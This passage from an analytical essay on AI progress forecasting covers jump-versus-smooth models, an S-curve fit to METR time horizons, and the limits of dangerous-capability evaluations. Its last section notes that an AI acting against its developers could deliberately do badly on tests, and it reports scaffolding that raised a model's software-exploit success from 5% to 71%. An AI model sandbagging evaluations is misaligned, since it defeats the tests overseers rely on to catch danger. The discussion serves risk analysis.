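The model also assumes that each missing ability requires its own insight. One insight might produce several abilities, or scaling might produce an ability that seemed to require a new insight, as it did when PaLM passed the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed.

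### Why many small advances look smooth

Progress that comes in jumps looks smoother when there are more of them. Suppose advances are all the same size and arrive at random, independently of one another. If we expect n of them over some period, the actual number typically differs from n by about √n, which is 1 ÷ √n as a share of n. That is 71% for two expected advances and 22% for twenty.

In this model, the chances look very different for two fields with the same expected total progress over the next decade if one is expected to make two large advances and the other twenty advances a tenth as large.

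| Outcome | Two large advances expected | Twenty small advances expected |
|---|---|---|
| No progress at all | 14% | About 2 in a billion |
| Half the expected progress or less | 41% | 1% |
| Twice the expected progress or more | 14% | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

This is why progress should be smooth in the crowded field Christiano describes, even though each small advance is unpredictable. It is also why Yudkowsky can accept that progress looks smooth in a period when all the advances happen to be small.

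But real advances differ in size, and the largest ones contribute most to the spread. If we expect one advance to make up a share w of the total, the spread can't be less than w, however many small advances accompany it. For the transformer, Epoch's figures imply a share of about 20%, and those of Gundlach and colleagues imply 72%. If the next decade offers a similar mix, the field will behave much like one with twenty small advances if the share is 20%, or two large ones if it is 72%. How smooth we should expect progress to be therefore depends on how much the transformer contributed, which is disputed.

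This calculation exaggerates the unevenness by treating each advance as having its whole effect at once. The transformer's advantage grew as people trained larger models, which spread its contribution over years.

### Progress as separate S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models a series of jumps in more detail. It suggests that each new technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, and that steady exponential progress comes from new curves starting as old ones flatten.

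They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had fitted an exponential to this kind of data. Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They then split ability into two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

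time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The last bracket equals 1 for a model that doesn't reason. The base and reasoning parts each follow an S-curve over time. They multiply because reasoning is useless without a good base model but makes a good one much more capable. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

If no new curve begins, this model implies that progress will level off soon. An S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, which the reasoning part reaches in June 2026, so that part could at most double afterwards. The base part is past its halfway point and has less than a doubling left. The time horizon could therefore grow less than fourfold after June 2026. METR's exponential and the two-part model give similar forecasts until July 2026 and then diverge.

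Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Growth then slows each time another curve flattens, and stops once the last one has. Progress therefore stays exponential only if people keep starting new curves. On this view, METR's forecast was implicitly a prediction that breakthroughs would continue.

The evidence for the two-part model is thin. The model has more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same 15 results they had used to fit it. It matched those results more closely than METR's curve did, but they measured errors in the time horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the latest models, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they are only trying to show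 that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model released departed from the paper's curve. He compares it to United Nations forecasts of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that a decline would level off even as it continued. METR's longest measured horizon more than tripled between November 2025 and April 2026, although the later figure is too long to be reliable.

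This counts against a plateau in early 2026, but less clearly against the general idea. A defender could say that a new curve had begun, which would be hard to refute because outsiders don't know what made the models of 2026 better. The idea therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a new curve, or it can fit any history.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also contains an example of how a series of S-curves can look like a single trend for decades and then stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and then turbojets, as engineers moved to a new one each time the old one reached its limits. The last generation got to about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for another, and the record still stands.

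### Reading trend lines and counts of missing ideas

A smooth trend is weaker evidence against future jumps than it looks. If large jumps come once every nine years on average, there is a 51% chance of none in any six-year period. Six smooth years therefore favour the hypothesis of no jumps over the hypothesis of one every nine years, but by less than two to one. We would need 27 smooth years to reach a ratio of 20 to 1.

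Extending a trend may already assume more advances like the transformer, as Cotra points out. Even then, the trend line gives only the average outcome, so quoting its date alone leaves out most of the uncertainty. If the line reaches AGI in 18 years by assuming two more jumps, the constant-rate model gives a 14% chance that no jump comes in that time.

Estimates of the number of missing ideas have the opposite problem, because their average can hide whether people get at least one jump as a warning, which is the most important difference. A warning requires at least two missing ideas, since the last one leads to the AGI itself. Yudkowsky's range was one to four big insights in 2021 and zero to two breakthroughs the size of the transformer in 2023. He gave no probabilities, but if we treat every number in each range as equally likely and the units as comparable, the average falls from 2.5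 to 1, and the chance of a warning jump falls from 75% to 33%.

The average also doesn't distinguish between zero jumps and one. These are Tyre's two worlds, and they call for different preparations, even though neither includes a jump that could serve as a warning.

### Tests meant to give early warning

AI companies use trend lines, but they also test their models for dangerous abilities and for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear first. If a model shows no precursor, the company assumes that it can safely scale up by a certain amount before testing again. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine this reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

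The method works if precursors appear early enough for the company to notice them and respond. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the gap between tests, or both abilities may appear together because they have a common cause. A new method could be such a cause.

Suppose a company tests its models after each fourfold increase in compute or equivalent improvement in methods. A new idea worth 7.2 times the compute, Epoch's median estimate for the transformer, would take the next model past a whole interval between tests. If the precursor and the dangerous ability both lay within that interval, the company would discover them in the same model.

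A jump can also happen without any new training. On one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with only 5% of a common type of flaw. Project Naptime researchers then gave the same model a better surrounding program, and it succeeded with 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish what a model can do but not what it can't, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

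Tests can still help after a jump. A company can test the finished model and, if the danger is that criminals will misuse it, decide not to release it. That works only if the testers are better than the criminals at finding what the model can do, and if nobody steals it. Companies are also more likely to catch a jump if they test whenever they change the training method, even if they use no more compute.

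The difficulty is greater if the AI itself might act against its developers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such an AI could deliberately do badly on a test, and that training it or using it inside the company could be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it. If the missing idea is the last one needed, developers might have no model that could reveal the danger until they have built one that could cause it.
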